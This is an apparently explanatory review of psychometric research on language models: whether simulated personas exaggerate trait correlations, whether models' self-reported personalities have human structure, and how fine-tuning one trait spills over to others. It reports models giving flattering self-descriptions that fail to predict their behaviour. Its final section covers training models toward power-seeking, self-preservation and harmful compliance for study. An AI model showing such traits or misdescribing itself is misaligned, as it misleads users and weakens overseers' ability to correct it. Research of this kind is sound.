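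A trait can still relate to both dimensions, so laziness and cruelty could be linked to some degree. The .77 correlation is between the model's links and people's impressions of invented characters. Like any correlation, it can't show whether the model's links are too strong.

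## Do models exaggerate trait links when they play people?

Models usually exaggerate trait links. When a language model answers questionnaires as hundreds of people, its answers correlate more strongly with one another than real people's answers do. Part of the gap exists because inattentive people make random errors, which weaken the correlations in human data. Another part exists because researchers build each simulated person from a few facts, which makes the simulated people too predictable. But some tests find little exaggeration, and hardly any tests include antisocial traits.

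### Nine questionnaires from twenty answers

*From Five Dimensions to Many* used data from 816 people in China who had answered 20 Big Five questions and nine other questionnaires. The nine covered stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, emotion regulation, perceived risk and views of the future. For each person, a model received only the 20 Big Five answers and had to complete the other questionnaires as that person would.

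The researchers then correlated each Big Five trait with each of the other scales, once using people's answers and once using the model's. They plotted the model's correlations against the human ones and fitted a line. A slope above 1 means the model's correlations are stronger on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 had a slope of 1.42, so a human correlation of .30 becomes about .43 in the model. The model's correlations consistently had the same sign as the human ones, and the human values accounted for 92% of the variation in them.

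All 12 model versions that the researchers tested had slopes above 1. The table shows five of them. For the third column, the model received a short description of the person instead of the 20 answers.

| Model | Slope | Slope from a description alone | Correlation between predicted and real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.62 | 1.54 | .44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.56 | 1.51 | .43 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.52 | 1.44 | .42 |
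| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.41 | 1.33 | .37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.38 | 1.36 | .38 |

Gemini's slope was still 1.42 when it answered each question separately, so the exaggeration doesn't seem to come only from matching earlier answers. Shuffling the Big Five questions made no real difference either.

### Is the difference only human noise?

The researchers attribute this to models answering like idealized participants, with little random error. The average reliability of the answers was .87 for models and .75 for people. When the researchers corrected the human correlations for attenuation, the weakening caused by random error, the slopes fell to around 1.0. This suggests that the models reproduce the links between traits and only appear to amplify them.

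Their other two tests are weaker. Correlations among 309 people who had not rushed through the questionnaires were about 8% stronger than in the full sample. That increase is in the expected direction, but it is small compared with 42%. They also added random noise to predictions from a simple statistical model, and its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. Noise lowers correlations in any data, so this doesn't show that a lack of noise makes a language model's correlations high.

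As a rough check, suppose the true links are equally strong in people and models, and every scale has the average reliability. The observed correlations would then be .75 times the true ones in people and .87 times the true ones in models, which gives a slope of .87 / .75, or 1.16. Even a model with no random error would have a slope of only 1 / .75, or 1.33. Gemini's slope of 1.42 and Claude's of 1.62 are both higher, so some exaggeration seems to remain after accounting for random error.

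This calculation is rough because it averages across scales that differ, and the .75 doesn't cover the Big Five scales, which had only four questions each. If their reliability was .65, the highest slope that noise could explain would be 1 / √(.65 × .75), or 1.43. Gemini's excess would vanish, and Claude's would shrink to about 13%. But the researchers corrected only the human correlations. Correcting the models' correlations as well, at a reliability of .87, would raise a slope of 1.0 to about 1.15. Noise therefore explains much of the gap, and perhaps nearly all of it in some models, but the data don't show that it explains the whole gap.

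### What a prediction leaves out

A person's stress depends on their job, health and finances as well as their personality. A model given only the personality has to leave these other influences out, so its predictions lack real differences between people as well as measurement error.

This raises correlations even when the predictor exaggerates nothing. For predictions from ordinary regression, which fits the best straight-line combination of the inputs,

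correlation of a trait with the predicted score = correlation of the trait with the real score / R,

where R is the correlation between predicted and real scores. Suppose neuroticism correlates with real stress at .3, and the five traits together predict stress at R = .6. Neuroticism then correlates with predicted stress at .3 / .6, or .5. The regression has made no mistake, but its predictions vary only in ways that the five traits can explain.

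Correlations between two predicted scales can grow even more. If stress and poor coping each correlate with neuroticism at .6 and have nothing else in common, they correlate at .36 in people. But if both were predicted from neuroticism alone, the predictions would correlate perfectly. Using five traits instead of one reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The study's regression baseline behaves this way. Before the researchers added noise, its slope was 1.55, higher than Gemini's. A regression has no beliefs about personality, so a slope of that size is not evidence that a language model has exaggerated beliefs.

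The researchers put more weight on a different baseline, which predicted answers from similarity in meaning and had a slope of .99. They concluded that matching words doesn't amplify correlations. But the slope equals the match between the baseline's pattern of correlations and the human pattern, multiplied by the ratio of their spreads, so a poor match lowers it. Human correlations explained 52% of the variation in the baseline's, so the match was √.52, or .72. The baseline's correlations were therefore about .99 / .72, or 1.37, times as spread out as the human ones, which means they were also too strong, and many didn't follow the human pattern.

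The models with the steepest slopes also predicted people's real scores best. The researchers took this as a sign that amplification is central to how the models work. A simpler explanation is that when two predictors use the same inputs, the one with less random error in its predictions will correlate more strongly with both the inputs and the outcomes.

Language models may add some exaggeration of their own by reducing a person to a summary. In their written reasoning, they often condensed the 20 answers into a short description, such as a sensitive, rather pessimistic person who is prone to worry. Such reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, so the researchers tested the descriptions directly. The descriptions alone produced nearly the full slope, and giving a model both the description and the answers raised the slope slightly. A general impression that influences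 every answer is much like the halo effect in human ratings.

### Simulated employees in Lithuania

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave models less information about each person. They used data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work performance, their engagement at work and their attitudes to organisational change. Each of 37 models filled in the questionnaires for 100 of these employees, using 11 facts about each person, such as age, education, job level and sector, but none of the person's answers.

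The models chose the midpoint of the scale more often than people did and the extremes less often. On the work performance questions, the typical model's answers varied between respondents only 55% as much as people's did.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that this narrow spread inflates correlations. But pulling every answer towards the middle by the same proportion leaves a correlation unchanged. What matters is which differences disappear. If s is the variance that two answers share and u is the variance specific to each one, their correlation is

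r = s / (s + u).

Suppose that in people the shared variance, s, is .30 and the specific variance, u, is .70, which gives a correlation of .30. A model with 55% of the human standard deviation has a total variance of .55², or about .30. If .18 of that is shared and .12 is specific, the correlation is .60. It doubles because the specific variance shrinks proportionally more than the shared variance.

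The merging of subscales shows that something like this happened. To check whether two subscales measure different things, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the heterotrait-monotrait ratio:

average correlation between items from different subscales / √(average within the first × average within the second).

A ratio near 1 means the two subscales are practically the same. The ratio exceeded .85 for 4 of the 12 pairs (33%) in people and for an average of 67% of pairs in the models. Only Qwen 3.5 397B matched the human count. The simulated employees tended to be good or bad workers in general, while real ones did well on some aspects of the job and poorly on others.

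This result is hard to explain by a lack of random error in the models' answers. Random error lowers the item correlations in the ratio's numerator and denominator by roughly the same proportion, so its effect largely cancels out. For example, if the three average correlations are .35, .50 and .50, the ratio is .70, and it stays at .70 if random error halves all three.

A second difference between the models and people is also too large for noise to explain. Among the employees, positive attitudes to change went with engagement, and engagement went with better performance. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives an indirect effect of .42 × .39, or .16. The median model had an indirect effect of .42, and five models had effects between .69 and 1.19. Correcting the human correlations for measurement error, with reliabilities of .92, .93 and .72 for the three total scores, raises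 the human effect only to about .22. This correction is approximate because the performance total combines quite different kinds of conduct, but the gap is still large enough to count as amplification.

A Gaussian copula, a statistical program with no knowledge of psychology, did about as well overall as the best language model. It creates artificial respondents whose answers have the same distributions and correlations as a real sample. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it to the 163 employees whom the models did not simulate. On a combined score for similarity to the full human sample, where 1 is perfect, the copula scored .82 and the best language model scored .81. The real answers of the 100 employees whom the models did simulate scored .89. A classifier could tell every model's respondents from real people almost perfectly, but it couldn't do so for respondents from a copula fitted to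 all 263 employees.

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) extended the comparison to 47 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The latest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in 5 of 10 product lines, and clearly higher in none. A second group of 100 real people scored below the best models, so the combined score is too imprecise at this sample size to rank models against people. The part of the score that compares correlations measures only their pattern, so it doesn't penalise a model for exaggerating every link equally. That exaggeration can lower the score only through other parts, such as the one for the indirect effect.

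In the follow-up, a regression using the same 11 profile facts predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than the overall frequency of each answer did. Two managers of the same age in the same sector can feel quite differently about their work, but a model given only their profiles has little basis for making their answers differ.

### Links that people don't show

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also checked whether models add links. They chose seven indirect paths whose effects in the employees were below .10 and not statistically significant. When they combined the respondents from all 37 models, four of the seven paths had statistically significant effects above .10.

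| Path | Effect in people | Effect in combined model data | Models showing it on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedication to work → readiness to act on change → task performance | .04 | .13 | 10 of 37 |
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → absorption in work | .09 | .22 | 20 of 37 |
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → task performance | .05 | .23 | 4 of 37 |
| Task performance → readiness to act on change → counterproductive behavior | −.02 | −.11 | 14 of 37 |

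The models may have invented these links, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to conclude that. All four effects have the same sign in people and models, so the models may instead be amplifying weak links that really exist. The second path is the most likely case of this, with an effect of .09 in people. The human sample is also small compared with the 3,673 simulated respondents. The margin of error for the main indirect effect in people was about .07. If the margin is similar for counterproductive behavior, the human effect could be between about −.09 and .05. In that case, the models' effect of −.11 looks too strong, but there could still be a weak link in people.

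If some models give generally higher answers than others, combining all 37 can also produce correlations that no single model has, just as mixing careful and careless respondents does. This may explain why the largest effect in the table appears in only 4 models when each is analyzed separately. Another possible reason is the small samples, about 100 respondents per model.

### Noisy answers and stable exceptions

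Some of the strongest exaggeration occurs in simulated political opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three, exaggerated most on the one survey it took.

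These simulations directly test the noise explanation, because Bang and colleagues also measured how consistently each simulated person answered the same question twice. For one model, Qwen3.8-27B, they first adjusted the answers to match the real totals within each party. The simulated people were then only about half as consistent as real people, but their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.21 times as strongly correlated as real people's. If missing noise were the whole explanation, these noisier answers should have been less correlated than real people's.

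Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, also found exaggerated trait links. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a Big Five questionnaire as people described in a few general sentences or by their demographics. With the general descriptions, correlations between the five traits were much higher than in people. The correlations were also higher with demographic descriptions, though less clearly. Those answers were unreliable, with only three or four of 13 scales reaching the usual reliability standard of .70.

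To reduce the exaggeration, researchers have tried to make models less predictable by raising the randomness of their answers, telling them to avoid stereotypes and writing life stories for the simulated people. Bang and colleagues found that these methods lower the correlations, but partly by making each simulated person inconsistent. Over ten days, real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases. With these methods, Qwen's simulated people switched in 15% to 18% of cases. Forcing them to answer consistently brought back much of the excess correlation.

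Bang and colleagues' own method instead gives each simulated person a level of political engagement, a set of values and lasting disagreements with their party on particular issues. For example, a loyal party member might always have disagreed with the party about taxes. Less engaged people get more of these disagreements. The researchers then make the answers steadier and adjust the totals to match published survey results. With Qwen on the main survey, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.10 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and the simulated people were 95% as consistent as real ones. Two groups of real people differed by a factor of 1.06 on the same measure of correlation.

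Adding irrelevant details such as hobbies worked less well, which suggests that the exceptions themselves matter. But the method needs survey totals for the population in question, and someone has to name each issue on which people may disagree with their party. Its results on GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed, and Bang and colleagues did not test it outside American politics. For personality, the equivalent would be to specify that a careless character is unusually kind, rather than letting the model infer from the carelessness how kind the character is.

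Other remedies have helped only partly or have overcorrected. Bang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers correlated too strongly across questions, and further training on preferred answers only partly helped. Bang and colleagues also tested a method that Moon and colleagues published in 2024, which has a model write life stories, then matches each story to a real respondent with similar demographics. With this method, correlations between opinions on unrelated issues were only about two-thirds as strong as in real people, and the simulated people were only about 60% as consistent. So amplification depends partly on how researchers construct the characters.

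### Where amplification fails to appear

Models don't exaggerate the effect of every fact they receive. In the Lithuanian audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail of a profile and had the model answer again. Switching the profile between manager and ordinary employee moved the answers by .49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of .46. Changing the level of education moved them by .33, compared with a real difference of .44, though only 15 employees had just a secondary education. Changing gender moved them by .06, and the real employees showed no detectable gender difference.

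A stated fact can therefore shift answers by about the right amount even when the links between answers are too strong. This is consistent with models leaving out individual differences. If managers' answers shift by the right amount but managers hardly differ from one another, job level explains too much of the variation.

Results are also mixed when models play characters with assigned personality traits. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) had three models answer the full HEXACO questionnaire as people with high or low levels of its six traits. They then compared the pattern of correlations between traits with that of 500 people from five countries and regions. The patterns matched at .43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and .06 for Llama-3.1-8B. Two groups of people matched each other at only .56, so DeepSeek came fairly close to the human standard, while Llama's pattern barely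 resembled the human one.

Part of the correlation pattern in this comparison reflects how the researchers assigned the traits, because they assigned them independently, whereas real traits occur in natural combinations. Feng and colleagues therefore also changed one trait at a time and measured how much the other five changed for each standard deviation of change in that trait. They compared these changes with the relationships between traits in 25,914 people.

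When the models played someone low on a trait, their other traits shifted partly as they do in humans, with a match of about .55 for each model. When they played someone high on a trait, the match fell to about zero or below. The shifts were often the wrong size in both cases. For low-trait characters, the average error ranged from .30 to .51 standard deviations, which is large when ordinary links between traits are around .2. The errors were larger for high-trait characters, reaching .87 in Llama. Some of the connections between traits also differed from the human ones, so these models didn't simply exaggerate the human pattern.

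### Carelessness and antisocial traits

Most of this evidence concerns traits other than carelessness and antisocial attitudes. *From Five Dimensions to Many* includes conscientiousness among the inputs, but none of its nine other questionnaires measures either trait. The political surveys didn't measure them, and the results that Bang and colleagues report from Shi and Haupt and from Moon and colleagues don't concern them either.

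Three studies come closer. One of the four suspicious paths in the Lithuanian audit leads to counterproductive work behavior, but it starts from task performance rather than carelessness. Petrov and colleagues measured conscientiousness, physical and verbal aggression, anger and hostility, but they compared the links between personality and aggression with results from another language model, not with people. Feng and colleagues measured Conscientiousness and Honesty-Humility and did compare them with people, but their overall scores combine all 15 pairs of traits, so the scores don't show whether the models made disorganised characters too dishonest.

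The practical effect of amplification depends on its size. The observed human correlation between conscientiousness and antisocial behavior is −.24. If a model exaggerated it as much as Gemini exaggerated other links, it would become −.34, only slightly stronger than the corrected human value of −.30. About 20% of the least conscientious fifth of characters would then be in the most antisocial tenth, compared with 19% at the corrected value. Doubling the corrected correlation to −.60 would raise that share to about 30%. The highest possible share is 50%, because the fifth contains twice as many characters as the tenth.

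## Does a model's own personality have the structure of a human one?

A model's own personality mostly lacks the structure of a human one. When chat models answer personality questionnaires as themselves, traits that are distinct in people merge, and most of the differences between models come from how they use the answer scale. Their answers are also a poor guide to how they behave. Chat models tend to describe themselves favorably, which can make their traits look like an exaggerated version of the human ones.

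### What would count as the same trait?

Psychologists infer a trait such as extraversion because people who say they enjoy parties also tend to say they like meeting strangers. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among all the answers. In people, Big Five questionnaires yield roughly five factors, and statements about tidiness belong to a different factor from statements about kindness. This grouping is called the questionnaire's factor structure. If models had human-like personalities, their answers should form the same groups.

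Measurement invariance is a stricter requirement. A simple equation for the answer to one question is

answer = baseline + weight × trait + error,

where the weight is how strongly the trait affects the answer. A questionnaire is invariant if each question has the same baseline and weight in both groups. A person and a model with the same level of the trait would then give the same answer on average. Without invariance, equal scores can have different causes. A person may agree with "I work carefully" because they do, and a model because its training rewarded answers that sound helpful.

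Early models did badly on both counts. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' answers to 50 Big Five questions with those of about a million people. The models agreed that they were extroverts and also that they were introverts. A second questionnaire lacked measurement invariance, meaning that its questions did not relate to the underlying traits in the same way for models as for people.

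Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave 365 British adults a HEXACO questionnaire and a dark-trait questionnaire, and gave both to each of three GPT models about 400 times. People's HEXACO answers grouped mostly by trait. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers grouped instead by the direction of the wording, and the first factor for each model consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, where agreement counts against the trait. The table shows how Honesty-Humility correlated with each dark trait.

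| Dark trait | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −.57 | .41 | −.24 | −.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −.50 | .41 | −.22 | −.13 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −.33 | .40 | −.22 | no variation |
| Entitlement rage | −.37 | .41 | −.23 | −.11 |

The models' dark-trait answers had too little in common for factor analysis, so it is doubtful that the scores measure those traits. GPT-3.5's four correlations are also almost identical, which suggests that one influence unrelated to the individual traits produced them all. Taken at face value, the scores give GPT-3.5 an invented link between honesty and cruelty, and GPT-4 a weaker version of the human link.

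### Four traits that merge

Peereboom and colleagues treated repeated answers from one model as a population. In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) instead treated each of 244 models, from 49 families, as one respondent. They first assessed whether the questions in five Big Five questionnaires made sense for a language model. The original questions did not, but versions adapted for models did, and they gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models.

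Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were effectively one, with correlations of .92 or more. In people, the same traits correlate at .17 to .43 in absolute value, even after correction for measurement error. The human figures come from a 2010 meta-analysis that *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses to generate simulated people.

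The jump from .43 to .92 would show extreme amplification only if the models varied about as much as people do, and these models hardly varied. When respondents are nearly alike, even a small influence on several scores at once can produce a very high correlation. Two such influences are a habit of choosing one end of the answer scale and a tendency to give flattering answers.

### Leaning towards one end of the scale

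Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured the first of these, response bias, in 56 instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow instructions). They compared the models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five inventory in which roughly half the items are reverse-scored, meaning that agreement lowers the trait score. A neurotic respondent should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with the reverse-scored "I keep my cool", but one biased towards high ratings will agree with both.

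For a respondent with trait level θ and bias b, on a scale with midpoint m, the expected averages are

ordinary statements: θ + b

reverse-scored statements, before recoding: 2m − θ + b.

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. So across respondents, the averages will correlate negatively if trait differences dominate and positively if bias differences do.

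| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | .73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | .64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | .81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | .61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | .68 |

If this correlation is ρ, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variance that trait and bias produce together. For conscientiousness, that share is 82% in models and 13% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

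Five of the models answered every question with the same number, but excluding them left all the model correlations at .55 or above. Most of the 56 models were small open ones. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased. Their bias matched the median person's on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The problem may therefore be smaller still in the stronger models released since.

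Response bias can also make a poor questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, including measures of risk-taking. Models' answers had reliabilities of .85 to .96 on those with few or no reverse-scored items, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. The consistency disappeared on those with about half the items reversed. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated tests recover stable profiles that differ between models. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is stable too, so a stable profile need not reflect personality.

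### Flattering answers

Social desirability bias depends on what a question means. It leads a respondent to agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", just as a calm temperament would. Meyer and colleagues' method therefore treats this bias as part of the trait, and reverse-scored questions don't remove it.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha and Eichstaedt, 2024) varied how many of 100 Big Five questions a model received in one conversation. With more questions, GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations towards the desirable end, enough to move an average person to the 88th percentile. According to Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), the shift emerges after about five questions, or immediately if the conversation reveals that the questions are a personality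 test. Shuffling or rewording the questions made no difference.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average scores for humans and for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Trait (scale of 1 to 5) | GPT-5 | People | Gap in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.69 | 3.98 | +1.1 |
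| Conscientiousness | 4.69 | 3.55 | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.10 | 3.18 | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 3.66 | +0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 3.04 | −1.1 |

Meyer and colleagues' models, by contrast, had trait estimates near the middle of the scale. Most were much smaller than GPT-5, and they received each question in a new conversation, where flattering answers are less common.

Models can also describe themselves favorably on average without their traits being correlated. If every model described itself as equally careful and equally kind, the two traits would have no measurable correlation across models, because neither would vary.

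### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 18 models. They first compared six small base models, which have had only pre-training, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The tuned versions' self-reports scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, about 0.5 higher on agreeableness and about 1 lower on neuroticism. Zierahn and colleagues also found a shift towards desirable traits.

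The links between traits also became tighter. In tuned models, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness, agreeableness, openness and extraversion, and fell with neuroticism. In base models, only its links with conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliable. The tuned pattern looks more like a human personality, though the data are repeated answers from just six models of each kind.

Han and colleagues then gave 12 tuned models tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of stereotyped associations, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's first answer. Only about 24% of the links between a self-described trait and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that human research predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-described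 agreeableness but had little consistent effect on whether it gave in to the user.

This comparison may be too demanding, because broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with a single behavior even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intentions correlated with behavior at .40 on average across three tasks, within the human range, but the Big Five still predicted almost nothing.

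However, a model can see its earlier answers in the same conversation and may simply act consistently with them. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between a model's answers and whether it gave in to users collapsed. Even in a shared conversation, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers (−.59).

Everyday requests give a similar result. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* used 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked the replies to traits and values through ratings by 681 people. The researchers calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply. On a 44-question Big Five questionnaire, the trait that a question measures explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers. Traits explained no more of the variation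 in the reply likelihoods than random groupings would.

The wording of the questionnaires accounts for part of this gap. The share of variation that traits explained fell from 49% to 24% when the researchers disguised the traits, for example by replacing "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". Much of the structure therefore seems to come from models recognising what a question is about. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the two measures are related in people. But the method scores a fixed set of replies, and a model's tendencies might show more when it writes freely.

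Human questionnaires might also measure the wrong things in models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that models have, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The answers formed five reliable factors, but the models' scores on them correlated at only .09 on average with people's ratings of the models' replies. Human ratings and ratings by other AI models correlated at .51, so the replies did differ in ways that raters could detect. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

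Verbosity was the partial exception, with self-descriptions and human ratings correlating at .40. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only 25 models, and self-described verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

### How much does one good-to-bad dimension explain?

A single good-to-bad dimension describes the average chat model's self-description fairly well. GPT-5 is on the favorable side of the human average for four of the Big Five traits, and instruction tuning moves models in that direction.

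It explains the differences between models less well. Most of the differences that Meyer and colleagues measured came from response bias, with some models favouring high numbers and others low ones, whatever the question. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found one component that accounted for 47.1% of the variance across 45 questionnaires. This component partly reflected how far models claimed human-like experiences, and social desirability contributed separately. Contreras found a broad "good assistant" factor, but guardedness was almost unrelated to it. As with the human general factor of personality, a component that many scales share need not be a single trait.

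Response bias alone can imitate a strong link between traits. If a share p of a scale's items is reverse-scored, the final score contains

trait + (1 − 2p) × bias.

Suppose two traits are unrelated, but the same bias affects the scales that measure them. The table shows the false correlation this creates when bias makes up 85% of the combined trait and bias variance, as in a typical model, or 12%, as in a typical person.

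| Share of items reverse-scored | False correlation in models | False correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | .85 | .12 |
| 25% | .59 | .03 |
| 40% | .18 | .01 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

If a questionnaire has no reversed items, a model that tends to pick high numbers will score high on both carelessness and cruelty. The correlation between the two traits across models would then look stronger than it is in humans. If the first scale measured carefulness instead, the same bias would make careful models look cruel, a correlation not found in humans.

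Flattering answers can produce a false link even on balanced scales. If some models have been trained more than others to sound helpful, their answers will score higher on both carefulness and kindness. In a sample split evenly between base and tuned models, a training shift of d standard deviations on each of two otherwise unrelated traits creates a correlation of d² / (d² + 4). A shift of one standard deviation gives .20 and a shift of two gives .50. Reaching .92 would take a shift of nearly seven, so this mixture probably can't explain the merged traits by itself unless models of the same kind are almost identical. Any correlation it does create reflects which models developers trained more heavily, and can appear even if no model associates carelessness with cruelty.

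## When one trait is trained into a model, which others change?

Training one trait into a model changes many others, typically by about a quarter as much as the trained one. Human correlations predict the pattern of these changes only loosely. Some of the change is unrelated to the trained trait, because further training tends to undo part of the earlier training that made the model a chatbot. The pattern also depends on the training method and on who wrote the training examples.

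Spillover is how much training one trait changes another, and a correlation across people doesn't measure it. If two traits correlate at r, people who are d standard deviations above average on the first are, on average, r × d standard deviations above average on the second. The corrected correlation between conscientiousness and antisocial behavior is −.30, so people who are two standard deviations below average in conscientiousness are, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations above average in antisocial behavior. But this compares different people, so it doesn't tell us what would happen to someone who became less conscientious. If a chaotic childhood made some people both careless and aggressive, teaching them to be more careful might leave their aggression unchanged.

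### Changing one trait in people

The closest human counterpart to fine-tuning is an experiment in which people practise a trait. SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* describes one by the psychologist Nathan Hudson. More than 460 students chose which traits to change and received matching tasks, such as donating money they would have spent on themselves. They answered personality questionnaires every week for four months.

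Tasks aimed at agreeableness lowered all three Dark Triad traits, even in students who had said they wanted to raise their dark traits. Tasks for the other Big Five traits, including conscientiousness, did not lower all three. This fits the correlations across people in *The Light vs. Dark Triad of Personality*, where the Dark Triad correlates at −.52 with agreeableness and only −.19 with conscientiousness.

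But the students chose their own tasks, so those who practised kindness may have been more ready to change. They also rated themselves, and weeks of being kind may have led them to give more flattering answers in general. No one practised being manipulative, so the experiment can't show whether raising a dark trait lowers agreeableness by a similar amount.

Therapy also has side effects on personality. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites a meta-analysis of 207 studies of clinical treatments, in which neuroticism fell the most and extraversion rose. The treatments were for problems such as depression, which are closely related to neuroticism.

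### Training 24 traits, one at a time

Researchers can train a model to show more or less of any trait, then test it on all the others. Hunter and colleagues did this for 24 traits. Some come from psychology, such as narcissism, spitefulness, agreeableness and Honesty-Humility. Others concern AI safety, such as power-seeking, self-preservation and claiming to be sentient. They used the small chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

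Hunter and colleagues trained the models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 50 written answers that strongly showed the trait. In the other method, called GRPO, the model wrote eight answers to each question, another model scored them for the trait, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers also tried prompting the models without training them, either with an instruction to show the trait or with eight examples of it.

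A separate model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored every test answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed a trait. Spillover from trait A to trait B is then

S(A → B) = score on B after training A − score on B before.

Before subtracting, the researchers converted each score s to log(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101, and divided the result by the spread of these values for that trait. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. This makes sense for traits that a chat model almost never or almost always shows.

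Across 237 successful runs, the other traits moved a median of 0.27 times as far as the target trait. This ratio ignores direction and includes changes that any training would have caused, so it means little that it is close to the average correlation between different Big Five traits in people (.20 to .24).

### Human correlations as a forecast

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the measured effects, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects were in the same order.

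| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training in the other two models | .71 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | .58 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | .58 |
| Training the same model by GRPO | .42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgement, with no theory to follow | about .35 |
| Training on neutral examples | .34 |
| Human correlations | .32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | .24 |
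| The reverse effect, from B to A | .18 |

The forecast from human correlations was slightly less accurate than Claude's free judgement. Its correlation with the actual changes rose to .41 for the pairs most strongly linked in people. It best predicted changes in narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests, with correlations of .49 to .71. It failed for self-preservation (−.14), which is unsurprising because psychologists have no standard trait for an AI's tendency to avoid being shut down.

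This is a weaker test of human psychology than it sounds. The 24 traits form 276 pairs, but the written summary of human evidence that Claude received covered only 27 of them, and some entries gave a theoretical argument instead of a measured correlation. Claude filled in the rest by rating each trait on six broad dimensions, such as low Honesty-Humility and empathy, and then calculating

predicted effect = 0.8 × similarity of the two traits' ratings × a reliability weight for each trait.

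The formula gives the same answer in both directions, so it could never predict that A affects B more than B affects A.

For the pairs with clear predictions, the median observed effect was 0.63 times the predicted size. Claude chose the 0.8 rather than deriving it from human data, so this result doesn't show that trait links are weaker in models than in people.

Conscientiousness is not among the 24 traits. The closest trait is strict adherence to established procedures, and the human forecast predicted changes in it poorly (.18). The study therefore provides little evidence about whether training a model to be careless makes it malicious.

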